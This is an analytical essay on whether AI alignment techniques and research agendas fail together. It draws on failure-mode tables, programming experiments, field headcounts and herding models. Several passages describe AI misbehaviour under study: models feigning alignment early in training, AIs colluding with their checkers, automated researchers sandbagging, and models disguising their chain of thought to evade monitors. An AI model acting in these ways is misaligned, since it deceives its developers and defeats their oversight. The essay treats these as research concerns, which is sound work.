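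In Google DeepMind's plan, training and monitoring could both fail if one shared assumption is wrong. Shah and colleagues assume that AI will not improve in large jumps unless the computing power and research effort behind it also jump. They accept that a single step from today's chatbots to an AI that made all human economic activity obsolete would very likely bring a major problem they had not foreseen.

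### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai looked for common causes by comparing seven alignment techniques:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give the kinds of answer that people rate highly. It is already a standard part of training.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces some or all of the human ratings with those of an AI, which judges answers against written principles.
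- Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a strong model on the imperfect judgements of a weaker supervisor, in the hope that the model will do better than its supervisor.
- In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that it is easier to argue for the truth than for a falsehood.
- Representation engineering finds patterns of activity in a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and changes them to change the model's behaviour.
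- Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions, with a stated degree of uncertainty, but would not pursue goals.
- In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard task among weaker AIs, a new AI learns to do what the person and the AIs achieved together, and the process repeats.

They then asked which of seven *failure modes* each technique has, meaning conditions under which the technique has a real chance of not providing safety.

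One such condition is the safety tax, the term safety researchers use when a safe system is less capable or more expensive than an unsafe one. Developers may refuse to accept that difference. Dung and Mai judge that it is small enough for RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong generalisation and representation engineering. Scientist AI would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, and amplification needs a person to divide up every task. Debate is expensive as its designers first imagined it, but AI judges might make it less expensive, so Dung and Mai rate it as unclear.

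Several alignment approaches could fail if AI becomes extremely capable or improves in a sudden jump. People can't reliably rate the answers of a model far more capable than they are, which would undermine RLHF. With RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker AI may supervise a stronger one, so a large enough jump could leave the supervisor too far behind. A human judge might also be unable to follow a debate between far more capable AIs. Dung and Mai expect representation engineering to work at any level of capability because it acts on the internal causes of behaviour.

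A model might also learn early in training to pretend to share its developers' aims. It could then give answers that earn good feedback, or evade representation engineering, which developers apply after the model has become capable. Dung and Mai think debate would expose such a model, citing mathematical results in which honest debaters can win. They think Scientist AI would avoid the problem because this kind of deception requires goals.

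Collusion between AIs threatens techniques that use one AI to check or train another. RLHF avoids this risk because people provide all its ratings. Training a model on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in many unrelated areas, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Dung and Mai see no reason to think that RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong generalisation or debate would prevent this. All four techniques also depend on work being easier to evaluate than to produce.

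The most widely shared failure mode is dangerous generalisation, in which a model behaves well in situations like those in its training but badly elsewhere. Dung and Mai find it in every technique except Scientist AI, which doesn't depend on training a goal-directed model to have good goals.

Their table has the following entries, where "yes" means that the technique has the failure mode.

| Technique | High safety tax | Extreme or sudden capability gains | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Evaluation no easier than generation | Dangerous generalisation |
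|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

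RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have identical entries, and RLHF differs from them only on collusion. Dung and Mai attribute this overlap to the common practice of training a network on huge amounts of text and then adjusting its behaviour. All three techniques belong to the adjustment stage and learn from someone's judgement of what is good. Combining them would give a developer much less protection than the number of techniques suggests.

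Debate and representation engineering have mostly different weaknesses. Representation engineering is vulnerable to early deception, which debate should catch. Capability gains, collusion, emergent misalignment and difficult evaluation are problems for debate but not for representation engineering. Both are vulnerable to dangerous generalisation. Dung and Mai recommend much more research on whether developers can combine the two, and on adding debate to current training methods.

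Scientist AI and amplification have few failure modes but a high safety tax. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might be better placed than competing companies to bear this tax, and consider Scientist AI the more practical of the two approaches.

### How far to trust the table

The entries are the judgements of two researchers, who describe their analysis as highly exploratory and uncertain. They ran no experiments to fill in the table. In several places their explanations also contradict it:

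- The table clears iterated amplification of early deception and collusion, but the text warns that AIs working on different parts of a task may be prone to both.
- The table has capability gains as unclear for Scientist AI, while the text concludes that they are a failure mode.
- The table and the main explanation both give dangerous generalisation as a failure mode of representation engineering, but a later passage leaves it out.

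The version that Dung and Mai published in July 2026 still has all three discrepancies. They don't affect the finding about RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation. But if the text is correct about amplification, then amplification has four failure modes instead of two, which makes it less attractive as a source of variety.

Dung and Mai also seem stricter with some techniques than with others. They don't count early deception as a failure mode for debate, because debate can expose a deceptive model "if successful". Yet they count deception as a failure mode for weak-to-strong generalisation, even though they accept that a good enough feedback process might prevent it there too. If they had judged debate the same way, debate and representation engineering would share deception as well as dangerous generalisation, and would be a much weaker pair.

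*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety* provides a partial check on Dung and Mai's assessment of representation engineering, because it covers steering, a closely related method. Like Dung and Mai, it lists the assumptions that deception is hard and that models generalise well from what developers want. But it also lists smooth progress, whereas Dung and Mai think the speed of progress makes little difference to representation engineering. So one of the entries that makes representation engineering look different from other approaches is open to dispute.

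The choice of techniques also affects the result. RLHF and RLAIF are variants of one procedure, so they were likely to have similar entries, and a sample with three kinds of interpretability would have produced a different cluster. Dung and Mai deliberately left out monitoring, testing and government controls. These are among the protections most likely to fail for different reasons, since monitoring is meant to limit harm after alignment training has failed. The table may therefore make a developer's full set of protections look more correlated than it is.

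Counting shared failure modes also doesn't measure how often techniques fail together. Suppose three techniques each fail 10% of the time. If they are independent, all three fail one time in a thousand. Now suppose they share a failure mode that occurs 20% of the time and raises each one's chance of failure from 5% to 30%. They still fail 10% of the time individually, and their joint failure rate is

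0.2 × 0.3³ + 0.8 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.55%

This is over five times the independent figure, but far below the 10% that perfectly correlated failures would give. The table would show the same three "yes" entries even if the failure mode were certain to defeat every technique, so developers also need to know how likely each condition is and how much damage it does.

The columns also differ in what happens when developers combine techniques. A technique that resists deception can compensate for one that doesn't, but costs add up, so developers who add representation engineering to debate pay for both.

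### Failed protections and failed projects

Dung and Mai ask when a technique would fail to protect people. A researcher choosing a project also has to ask whether it will produce a usable technique. RLHF has clearly succeeded as a research project, since developers use it widely, but it might still fail to protect people from a deceptive model. Scientist AI looks promising as a protection, but it may never become competitive enough for anyone to rely on.

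Debate, amplification and Scientist AI have little in common in the table, but they are less diverse than they appear there because all three need time. According to Dung and Mai, nobody had shown that debate could be part of a state-of-the-art system, or trained such a system by amplification, and Scientist AI was still a proposal. If powerful AI arrives before they are ready, all three will fail together. RLHF and RLAIF would be available, but they could fail together after deployment.

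The unfinished projects could all fail if advanced AI arrives early, and the finished techniques could all fail if models become deceptive early. To avoid joint failure, the field has to consider both possibilities.

The two kinds of failure combine in the example of the ten protections. A project with a 10% chance of producing the unreliable but unrelated protection would lower the 5% risk by an expected 0.25 percentage points. A project certain to produce another protection that the common cause defeats would lower it by far less.

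### Separate teams and shared mistakes

People might hope that separate teams will make different mistakes because they work separately. Software engineers once relied on this in N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a direct test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, the same specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each student had to write a program that read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor, and the students were not allowed to discuss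 the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On each of two tests, eight programs failed.

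The students often made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined appeared at both universities. One of the most experienced programmers made several of the same mistakes as others. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

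Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicted, not that it was useless. They also warned that their result might not extend to other programs. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the critics had described it inaccurately.

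The students worked from the same specification in the same programming language, so their failures were more likely to overlap than those of alignment techniques with quite different designs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers to test whether more variety would help, using 23 models, five agent systems and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the initial 200 tests, and 27 of those also passed the next million. Two or more programs still failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Of the 146 pairs of failing programs written in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same tests. Many programs computed the circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle containing them.

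Redundancy still helped. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and had each group decide by majority vote. The average number of failures per million tests fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups. The worst program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times. Voting removed errors peculiar to one program but not errors that two of the three shared, so some common failures remained, as in the example of the ten protections.

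### Measurements of AI safety techniques

Experimenters can count joint failures in programming experiments because they know the right answer to every test. Alignment researchers don't have the right answers for AI more capable than themselves, but some work in 2026 measured related things on existing models.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) examined 1,601 methods that AI agents proposed for fixing known alignment problems. For each problem, the agents converged on one training method from the dominant literature. On power-seeking, 95% of the methods used preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between better and worse answers. This shows that many research attempts can converge on the same method, but nobody tested whether the proposed methods would fail together.

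*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports measured results for one technique, consistency training, which teaches a model to behave more consistently without needing human labels. In models that the experimenters had deliberately misaligned, it reduced emergent misalignment and reward hacking, which is scoring well without doing the intended task. But it tended to increase sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. Dung and Mai's table has no entry for a technique that makes a failure worse, and defence-in-depth calculations rest on the assumption that a useless protection is at least harmless. The experiment did not cover deceptive alignment, the failure that matters most to the comparison between debate and representation engineering.

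The closest measurement of overlap concerns the safeguards developers place around a finished model. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) found that seven such safeguards did not fail independently, but could not establish that similarities between them were the reason. No study appears to have tested techniques such as RLHF, debate and representation engineering against the same set of failures and counted how often they fail together.

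## How concentrated is alignment research, and what happened when shared assumptions failed?

Alignment researchers can't yet measure how often their techniques fail together, but they can count how many people work on each one. Even the total is uncertain. A 2025 count found 68 active technical AI safety organisations with about 620 full-time-equivalent staff, roughly twice the 300 that its compiler had estimated for 2022. The compiler used web searches and an AI research tool to find organisations, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. This leaves out people who do similar work at places that don't call themselves safety organisations. A reader from the Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that many Chinese groups were missing, and that the centre had about 18 technical staff rather than 10. The list also includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40,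 which inflates the total.

The count is a poor measure of concentration because the compiler gave each organisation a single topic. All 40 people counted at Anthropic are therefore listed under interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. But Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists thirteen safety teams at Anthropic, only one of which is interpretability.

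### Counts by approach

The matching lists of assumptions for inoculation prompting and steering come from Arb Research's review. It covers the year to 30 November 2025 and divides the field into about 70 research agendas, which are groups of projects with similar methods or aims. The reviewers collected more than 3,000 links from paper archives, forums and newsletters, filtered them with a language model, and sorted the rest by hand. For each agenda, they list papers and posts and usually guess how many full-time staff work on it. The listings under the review's main headings add up to the following totals.

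| Heading | Papers and posts listed | Largest staff estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box safety (shaping and controlling a model's behaviour) | 222 | Iterative alignment, over 500 |
| White-box safety (interpretability) | 202 | Reverse engineering, 100–200 |
| Evaluations (testing models) | 183 | Capability tests and red-teaming, 100 or more each |
| Theory | 65 | No estimate above 10 |
| Multi-agent work | 62 | Tools for aligning several AIs, 10–15 |
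| "Make AI solve it" | 25 | AI explanations of AIs, 15–30 |
| Safety by construction | 13 | Guaranteed-safe AI, 10–100 |

The first three headings contain nearly four fifths of the listings. By contrast, few people work on ARC's long-shot attempt to explain networks mechanistically, which has an estimated staff of 1 to 10.

These figures are better for comparing approaches than for measuring the field. A paper can appear under several agendas, and a person can count towards several staff estimates. For example, a paper by OpenAI researchers on "persona features" appears three times. The lower ends of the staff estimates add up to about 1,640 people, far more than the 620 in the count of organisations. Much of the difference comes from iterative alignment, which is mostly the work of teams at AI companies who adjust models after initial training.

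The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and used only public information. They say they mostly found work on problems that are already clear enough to write papers about, so early ideas are probably more common than they appear in the table. Someone from AE Studio, whose research the review covers, found that the list originally gave plausible but nonexistent titles for three of the company's papers, although the links led to real work. The list now has the right titles.

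The review has about 800 links, compared with about 300 in the 2024 edition. Only part of this increase reflects growth in the field, which the reviewers put at around 20% a year. They say that they also looked harder.

The number of people working on alignment also depends on what counts as alignment. Nguyen and Barnett (2026), in *PSA*, pointed out that much of the safety community does indirect work such as capability tests, risk assessment and policy. Their original title claimed that almost nobody was working on alignment, but in a later edit they called this unnecessarily provocative and narrowed the claim to people working *directly* on aligning *superintelligent* AI. A commenter on *PSA* estimated that a few hundred people do direct alignment work, counting interpretability and research on how models generalise. The commenter added that incremental improvements had received much more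 investment than methods meant to keep working however capable AI becomes.

Surveys give some idea of whether researchers think this is a good division of effort. In *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, published by May 2024, alignment researchers doubted that current agendas covered the plausible approaches well. They were good at predicting which approaches their colleagues considered promising, so the gaps probably didn't come from misjudging what was popular. In a smaller survey, *What is the alignment community thinking*, 14 researchers responded to 14 statements. CaML, the AI safety group behind it, meant it to start discussion and did not claim to cover the field exhaustively.

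### How grouping changes the answer

Economists measure concentration in a market by squaring each company's share and adding up the squares. Dividing 1 by the result gives the number of equal-sized companies that would make the market equally concentrated:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

The same formula works for research. The 772 listings in the table come from 74 entries in the review. The field looks varied if each entry counts as its own approach (N ≈ 42), but much less so if each of the seven headings does (N ≈ 4.5).

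The listings can also be divided only by whether the work would still be useful if powerful AI turned out to be very different from today's language models. If everything under theory and safety by construction counts as useful in that case, and everything else as useless, the useful group has about a tenth of the listings and N ≈ 1.2. This classification is crude, because some of the theoretical work is about neural networks and some multi-agent research would apply to almost any kind of AI. But even if a fifth of the listings would still be useful, N would rise only to about 1.5.

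A count of topics can therefore make a field look much less exposed to correlated failure than it is. Iterative alignment is a smaller example. The reviewers divide it into six topics, including changes to a model's initial training, later adjustments and steering, but give all six the same general theory of change. The largest topic has only 16 of the 43 listings, but all 43 depend on the same assumptions.

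Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) groups agendas by the problem they address. It lists 24 that could help with the difficulty of specifying human values, but only six that could help with making an AI accept shutdown or correction. The 24 are not necessarily one bet, since agendas can approach the same problem from different assumptions. But with six agendas, fewer can fail before none are left.

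Very few people are working on the case where the assumption about language models is wrong. One agenda, with an estimated 1 to 10 staff, starts from the possibility that future AI will run on a different kind of hardware and that current tools for reading and steering networks will not work on it. This division of effort may be reasonable, because in the example of the 100 researchers, joining the majority was still the better choice when the shared assumption was 90% likely to be true.

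### Reinforcement-learning agents

Safety researchers have shared a view of future AI before and had to revise it. Until shortly before 2022, many of them studied reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn rewards. The group that argued for a research portfolio in 2022 cited this as an example of poor allocation. They wrote, without giving a headcount, that the safety community had spent "a very large fraction" of its resources on reinforcement learning because a few early researchers considered it the most promising route to human-level AI.

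Part of the argument for focusing on reinforcement learning was that it is more general. Any problem of learning from labelled examples can be rewritten as a reinforcement-learning problem, so safety methods for reinforcement learning should also work for learning from labelled examples. The group answered that rewriting a problem this way isn't a good idea just because it's possible, since reinforcement learning adds difficulties that were much harder to make progress on. Meanwhile, most machine learning researchers were working on other kinds of deep learning. That work produced language models, which learn mostly by predicting text and became the most capable general systems.

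Much of the earlier research turned out to be useful anyway. The human-feedback method that taught an AI to do a backflip was a forerunner of RLHF. Researchers had also studied reward hacking in reinforcement learning agents, and they now study it in language models. Developers have since returned to reinforcement learning to train models to reason. Arb Research estimates that 20 to 70 people still work on the safety of reinforcement learning, and Steven Byrnes, a researcher in the review, expects powerful AI to use a form of it that nobody has invented yet.

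So the projects lost value together, but only partly and temporarily. The main harm was delay, because few safety researchers were studying language models when the models were small. Nobody has measured this delay. The group that complained about it was promoting safety research on deep learning, which gave it some motive to think the delay was large.

### Sparse autoencoders

A more recent shared bet was on sparse autoencoders, a tool for interpretability. A neural network represents ideas as patterns of activity across many artificial neurons, and one neuron usually takes part in many unrelated patterns. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns to rewrite this activity as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. Researchers hoped that each feature would correspond to one understandable concept, so that they could look for features related to deception and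 find out whether a model was deceiving them.

Arb Research estimates that 50 to 100 people worked on sparse autoencoders and related methods. It lists 44 papers and posts on them, more than for any other area except red-teaming, in which researchers attack models to find their weaknesses. Arb says the funding came from "everyone, roughly".

In 2025, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported negative results from applying sparse autoencoders to practical tasks and announced that they were giving the research lower priority. Other results cast doubt on the assumption that the features sparse autoencoders find are a network's real components. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that two autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, though they should find roughly the same ones if the assumption were true. Another paper reported that sparse autoencoders can "interpret"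 networks with random settings, which have not learned any concepts. An understandable feature is therefore weaker evidence about how a model thinks than it seems.

Sparse autoencoders still had uses. Dana Arad and colleagues found them good for steering models if researchers choose the right features. Others adapted them to compare a model before and after further training, and Arb Research estimates that 10 to 30 people now work on such comparisons. Neel Nanda, who had co-written papers on sparse autoencoders, became lead author of Google DeepMind's proposal for "pragmatic" interpretability. Its supporters use simpler tools on specific safety problems instead of trying to reverse-engineer a whole network. Researchers who changed direction could keep working on the same models with many of the same skills.

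Even if all of the estimated 50 to 100 people had wasted a full year, the field would have lost 50 to 100 person-years of work, and it does at least 600 a year. This seems closer to ordinary learning than to the failure of a field.

However, people who moved to simpler tools didn't necessarily abandon the broader assumption. Sparse autoencoders, lie detectors and most other interpretability tools depend on a network's internal activity showing what the model is doing in a form people can use. Arb Research lists several critiques, including one that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. If that is right, it applies to much of the work under the white-box heading, including the work that replaced sparse autoencoders.

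### What early discovery is worth

In the example of the 100 researchers, everybody chose a project once and kept it. Real researchers can change direction, and often do. The 2023 edition of *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* said that the active agendas had "changed completely" in the five years since its author entered the field.

Suppose the 100 researchers find out halfway through whether their shared assumption is true. It has a 20% chance, as before. If it is false, they all move to a second assumption, which is independent of the first and also has a 20% chance. Each researcher then has a 5% chance of success in the remaining half if the new assumption is true. The field's chance of success is

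0.2 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰) + 0.8 × 0.2 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) ≈ 36%

This is the same chance, to the nearest percentage point, as if 50 researchers had worked on each assumption from the beginning. If the researchers never change direction, the chance is 20%. Retraining makes little difference. Even if it takes up half of the remaining time, the chance is about 35%. But if the researchers find their mistake with only 1% of the time left, the chance falls to about 22%.

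A crowded field can therefore do as well as a divided one if it discovers false assumptions early and has something else to try. The need for an alternative is easy to overlook because the example assumes that everyone can start productive work on a new idea at once. Researchers did discover the false assumptions early in both earlier cases. With reinforcement learning, they could see which kind of AI was making progress, and with sparse autoencoders, they could test the features on existing models. They may not be able to discover so early that some of the field's current assumptions are false.

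### Readable reasoning

Current reasoning models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. People or other AIs can read these steps to look for signs of deception or sabotage. This works only if the text reflects the reasoning that produces the answer and stays readable as models change. Arb Research estimates that 10 to 100 people work on monitoring chains of thought, and lists 17 papers and posts on the topic.

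Many other people also assume that models will reveal their reasoning. Arb Research's theory of change for iterative alignment, an area with over 500 staff, ends with "Maybe assume that thoughts are translucent." Researchers who test for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, also want to examine its reasoning, because its final answers may look harmless. If models stopped revealing their reasoning, many more projects would suffer than just those studying chains of thought.

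The evidence against the assumption is substantial but not conclusive. Yanda Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models' chains of thought don't always reflect their actual reasoning, and other researchers found that some chains of thought are illegible. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI warned that training models to avoid suspicious reasoning may lead them to disguise it. But Scott Emmons and colleagues found that models struggle to evade a monitor when a task is too hard to do without writing out their reasoning. Amy Deng and colleagues argued that a chain of thought can be very informative even when it is not strictly faithful.

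Researchers at least knew about the risk early. Tomek Korbak and colleagues called chain-of-thought monitoring a "fragile opportunity" in the title of their 2025 paper. Emmons and colleagues proposed a practical way to measure how easy a model's reasoning is to monitor, which could give developers warning before this monitoring stops working. If it does, developers could still monitor what models do and use tools that read the models' internal activity.

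If researchers discover that a new model's reasoning is no longer informative before anyone deploys it, they lose a useful tool but can switch to others. If developers are already relying on the monitor, it could miss the behaviour that would have shown them it was failing. Several other protections might also be failing for the same reason, as in the example of the ten protections with a common cause.

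### AI systems as alignment researchers

The newest common bet is that AI will do much of the alignment research. Nguyen and Barnett write that many people are aligning current and next-generation models so that those models can help align later ones, in the hope that this will keep working all the way to superintelligence. If it does, today's researchers only need a method that makes slightly more capable AI trustworthy enough to take over the next part of the work, rather than one that works for superintelligent AI.

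Counting topics understates the bet on having AI solve alignment, too. Arb Research's review has only 25 listings under "Make AI solve it", but another 12, on using models to improve and align other models, are under iterative alignment. Between 50 and 150 people also work on having AI generate the data for alignment training, partly because human feedback may not be an adequate guide for superhuman models. Google DeepMind has a team for automated alignment research.

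Several other plans depend on the bet at least in part:

- AI control is research on getting useful work out of models that may be trying to sabotage it. Its value depends partly on whether that work includes safety research.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation and debate are meant to let people supervise AI more capable than themselves, which they would have to do if AI were proposing new alignment methods.
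- The designers of Scientist AI hope that it will speed up science and help people to build more powerful AI safely. It had few weaknesses in common with other techniques in Dung and Mai's comparison, but part of its theory of change is the same.

Theoretical work that people expect to finish themselves depends less on automation, but AI may become powerful before they finish. Leaders at three of the five large AI companies in Arb Research's comparison have given dates for fully automating AI research and development, ranging from mid-2027 to 2035. If AI takes over the research that makes models more capable but cannot do the research that makes them safe, human alignment researchers will have very little time.

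The assumption could fail in two ways. First, AI might be unable to do the difficult, open-ended parts of alignment research. People would probably notice fairly soon because the work would be poor. They could then do those parts themselves or put more effort into other approaches, and keep any experiments, code and results they had checked. This would be ordinary trial and error, provided enough people still had the skills to continue.

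Alternatively, AI might produce research that looks good but is wrong. Johannes Gasteiger and colleagues found that automated researchers can subtly "sandbag", or deliberately perform below their ability. AI researchers that don't sandbag could still make the same mistakes as the AIs that check their work. Shashwat Goel and colleagues argue that capable models think alike, and that this undermines the use of one AI to oversee another. Consistent with this, Ron and colleagues' AI programmers made shared mistakes, and AI agents converged on the same training methods when they proposed fixes for alignment problems. Many copies of one model may do as much work as a large group of people, but the copies can share a blind spot that the whole group would not.

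Christiano guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down, in which case developers could no longer safely rely on AI for alignment research. Suppose the automation bet therefore has roughly a 70–80% chance of being sound, and 99 of the 100 researchers in the earlier example depend on it. Each researcher's individual chance of success is still 2%.

| Chance that the bet is sound | Hundredth researcher joins the others | Hundredth researcher takes the unrelated 0.5% project |
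|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.0016 | 0.0013 |
| 75% | 0.0014 | 0.0015 |
| 70% | 0.0011 | 0.0017 |

With these numbers, Christiano's range includes the point where joining the crowd stops being the better choice. The result depends on the invented 2% and 0.5% as much as on his guess. Still, a researcher who thinks automation will probably work can do more good by preparing for the case where it doesn't.

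## Why do researchers crowd onto the same ambitious idea?

Alignment researchers gather on a few approaches. If they all ranked projects by marginal contribution, they would spread out without anyone organising it, because each project would become less attractive as more people joined. Some may have good reasons for joining a popular approach, since it can be popular because it is promising. Others may be herding, which means choosing a project because others have chosen it, beyond what their own evidence supports. You can't tell these cases apart from a headcount, because fifty people on a project may each have worked out that it was the best one, or two may have done so and the other 48 followed them.

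### Convergence on the evidence

The alignment researcher John Wentworth said in an interview that he, Scott Garrabrant and Paul Christiano were all working on basically the same problem of what abstraction is and where people's concepts come from. He said they had come to it from extremely different directions, and he called this convergent evolution. He also thinks people's views of alignment tend to become more similar the longer they work on it.

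One reader took this as a reason not to diversify for its own sake. If several researchers each find similar agendas the most promising, the reader would rather they pursue those agendas than switch to spread the field's bets. Another participant accepted that the winning approach might come from further work on existing ones. But that would require the existing approaches to be bad enough to leave the field in serious trouble, yet good enough for a variation on one of them to work.

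The value of agreement depends on how people reached it. Suppose that exactly one of two approaches, A and B, is right, and that each researcher's own judgement picks the right one two times in three. If three researchers judge separately and all choose A, the chance that A is right is

(2/3)³ / ((2/3)³ + (1/3)³) = 8/9

If one of them judged and the other two copied, it is only 2/3. Wentworth's example is fairly good evidence because the three started so far apart. But it is one researcher's account of his own work, and people in a small field read one another, so the three judgements were probably not completely independent.

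### Information cascades

People can also herd when each of them reasons correctly and wants only to find the right answer. *A simple model of herd behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) both showed this. An information cascade begins when people do best by following those ahead of them, regardless of their own information.

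In the simplest version, people choose in turn between A and B, which are equally likely to be right. Each person has a private signal, such as an impression from their own reading or experiments, that is right two times in three. They can see earlier people's choices but not their signals.

The first person follows their own signal. Suppose they choose A. The second person can tell that the first person's signal favoured A. If the second person's signal also favours A, they choose A. If it favours B, the two signals cancel out, and they toss a coin.

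Suppose the first two people have both chosen A and the third has a signal for B. The first choice certainly reflected a signal for A, and the second probably did, unless it came from a coin toss. Together they outweigh the third person's signal, leaving A with a 5/9 chance of being right. The third person therefore chooses A regardless of their own signal. The fourth person learns nothing from that choice and so faces the same decision, as does everyone after them. If the first two had chosen differently from each other, their choices would have cancelled out, and the third person would have been in the same position as the first.

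After two people, a cascade has started on the right option with probability 5/9 and on the wrong one with probability 2/9. In the remaining 2/9 of cases, the next pair starts again with the same odds. The herd therefore settles on the right option five times in seven and on the wrong one two times in seven, matching the general formula that Bikhchandani and colleagues derive. Someone choosing alone would be wrong one time in three, so imitation helps a little, but the benefit stops growing after the first few people. If 99 people voted according to their own signals, the majority would be wrong less than one time in a thousand, but 99 people in a cascade are still wrong about two times in seven. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three people who judged separately.

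A slightly better-informed leader can make this worse. If the first person's signal is slightly more accurate than everyone else's, the second person always follows it, and the whole herd depends on one judgement. If it is slightly less accurate, the second person uses their own signal, and everyone from the third onwards does better. This is a concern for a small field in which newcomers look to a few respected researchers.

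One important difference between the example and alignment research is that alignment researchers publish their reasons as well as their choices. When people can see each other's signals, a long enough run of contrary evidence will turn the group around, so a cascade requires reasons that are hard to communicate or that newcomers don't check. Someone who chooses a topic by looking at which teams are hiring is much closer to the example than someone who has read the arguments.

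The other difference is that in the example, the hundredth person to join A adds as much as the first. Suppose instead that each person on an approach adds 90% as much as the one before, as in the example of the 100 researchers. A second researcher whose signal disagreed with the first's would then choose B rather than toss a coin, because B would be as likely to be right and nobody would be working on it. If the second researcher chooses A, the third through seventh will follow, whatever their own signals. The eighth will still think A is twice as likely to be right if their signal favors B, but joining the seven people already on A would add only 0.9⁷, or 48%, as much as the first person did. The eighth researcher therefore follows their own signal, and the cascade ends.

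A cascade among researchers who considered their marginal contribution would therefore be short. If many more researchers join, they are probably ranking projects by stand-alone value or have some other reason to work on the same one.

Even a long cascade is fragile because it depends on the signals of its first few members. A public result slightly less informative than one person's private signal can make the next person think for themselves. Bikhchandani and colleagues give a possible example from a village in New Mexico, where 60% of the growers studied had adopted a hybrid corn by 1947 because it yielded three times as much as the old seed. Two years later only 3% were growing it, because the villagers had decided it tasted worse. By contrast, when people conform because they like to fit in or because others punish deviation, the habit gets harder to break as more people adopt it.

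### Reputation

A researcher may also follow the crowd to protect their career. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) argued that managers sometimes ignore substantial private information and copy other managers' investments. This is bad for society but can be rational for a manager whose future jobs depend on seeming to have good judgement.

Suppose half of all researchers are good judges and the other half are poor judges who in effect toss coins. Good judges all reach the same view, which is right two times in three, so they make the same mistakes. Two researchers choose between A and B, and an employer who sees both choices later finds out which was right. If the employer thinks both followed their own judgement, the chance that the second researcher is a good judge is as follows.

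| Outcome for the second researcher | Chance that they are a good judge |
|---|---|
| Right, along with the first | 63% |
| Wrong, along with the first | 55% |
| Right alone | 44% |
| Wrong alone | 22% |

Being wrong along with the first researcher is better for the second researcher's reputation than being right alone, because two good judges would never have disagreed. If the employer realises that the second researcher would have copied the first anyway, the employer learns nothing from the choice and still puts the chance that the second is a good judge at 50%. That is higher than it would be if the second had chosen differently, whether the choice turned out right or wrong.

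Scharfstein and Stein's model exaggerates the penalty for being right alone, since real experts disagree all the time. They thought that herding required good judges to share at least some of their errors. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) argue in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, a comment on the original paper, that shared errors are necessary only in a special case. In their version, good judges make mistakes independently, and a manager who wants to look like one tries to back whatever will turn out right. If opinion already leans towards A and a colleague has just chosen it, A remains the better guess even for a manager whose own signal favours B. In a long enough sequence of managers, this kind of herding is certain to occur.

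In long-shot research, shared blame matters more than the wish to back a winner, since anyone who wanted a winner would avoid a project with a 2% chance of success. Such a project is normally a bad career choice, because it will probably fail and an employer can't easily tell bad luck from bad judgement. But once many respected people are working on it, their presence shows that it was a reasonable bet, so failure does a researcher little harm. These colleagues can also review the work, cite it and offer the next job. A less popular project might therefore be riskier for the researcher even if it is more likely to succeed.

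This may partly explain why Shulman's advice doesn't spread people out. He gives altruists good reasons to accept a high chance of achieving nothing, but those reasons don't protect anyone's career. A researcher who wants to follow the advice with the least career risk would pick the long shot that everybody else is already taking. Funders can also draw researchers to the same idea, since a topic with grants is safer than one without.

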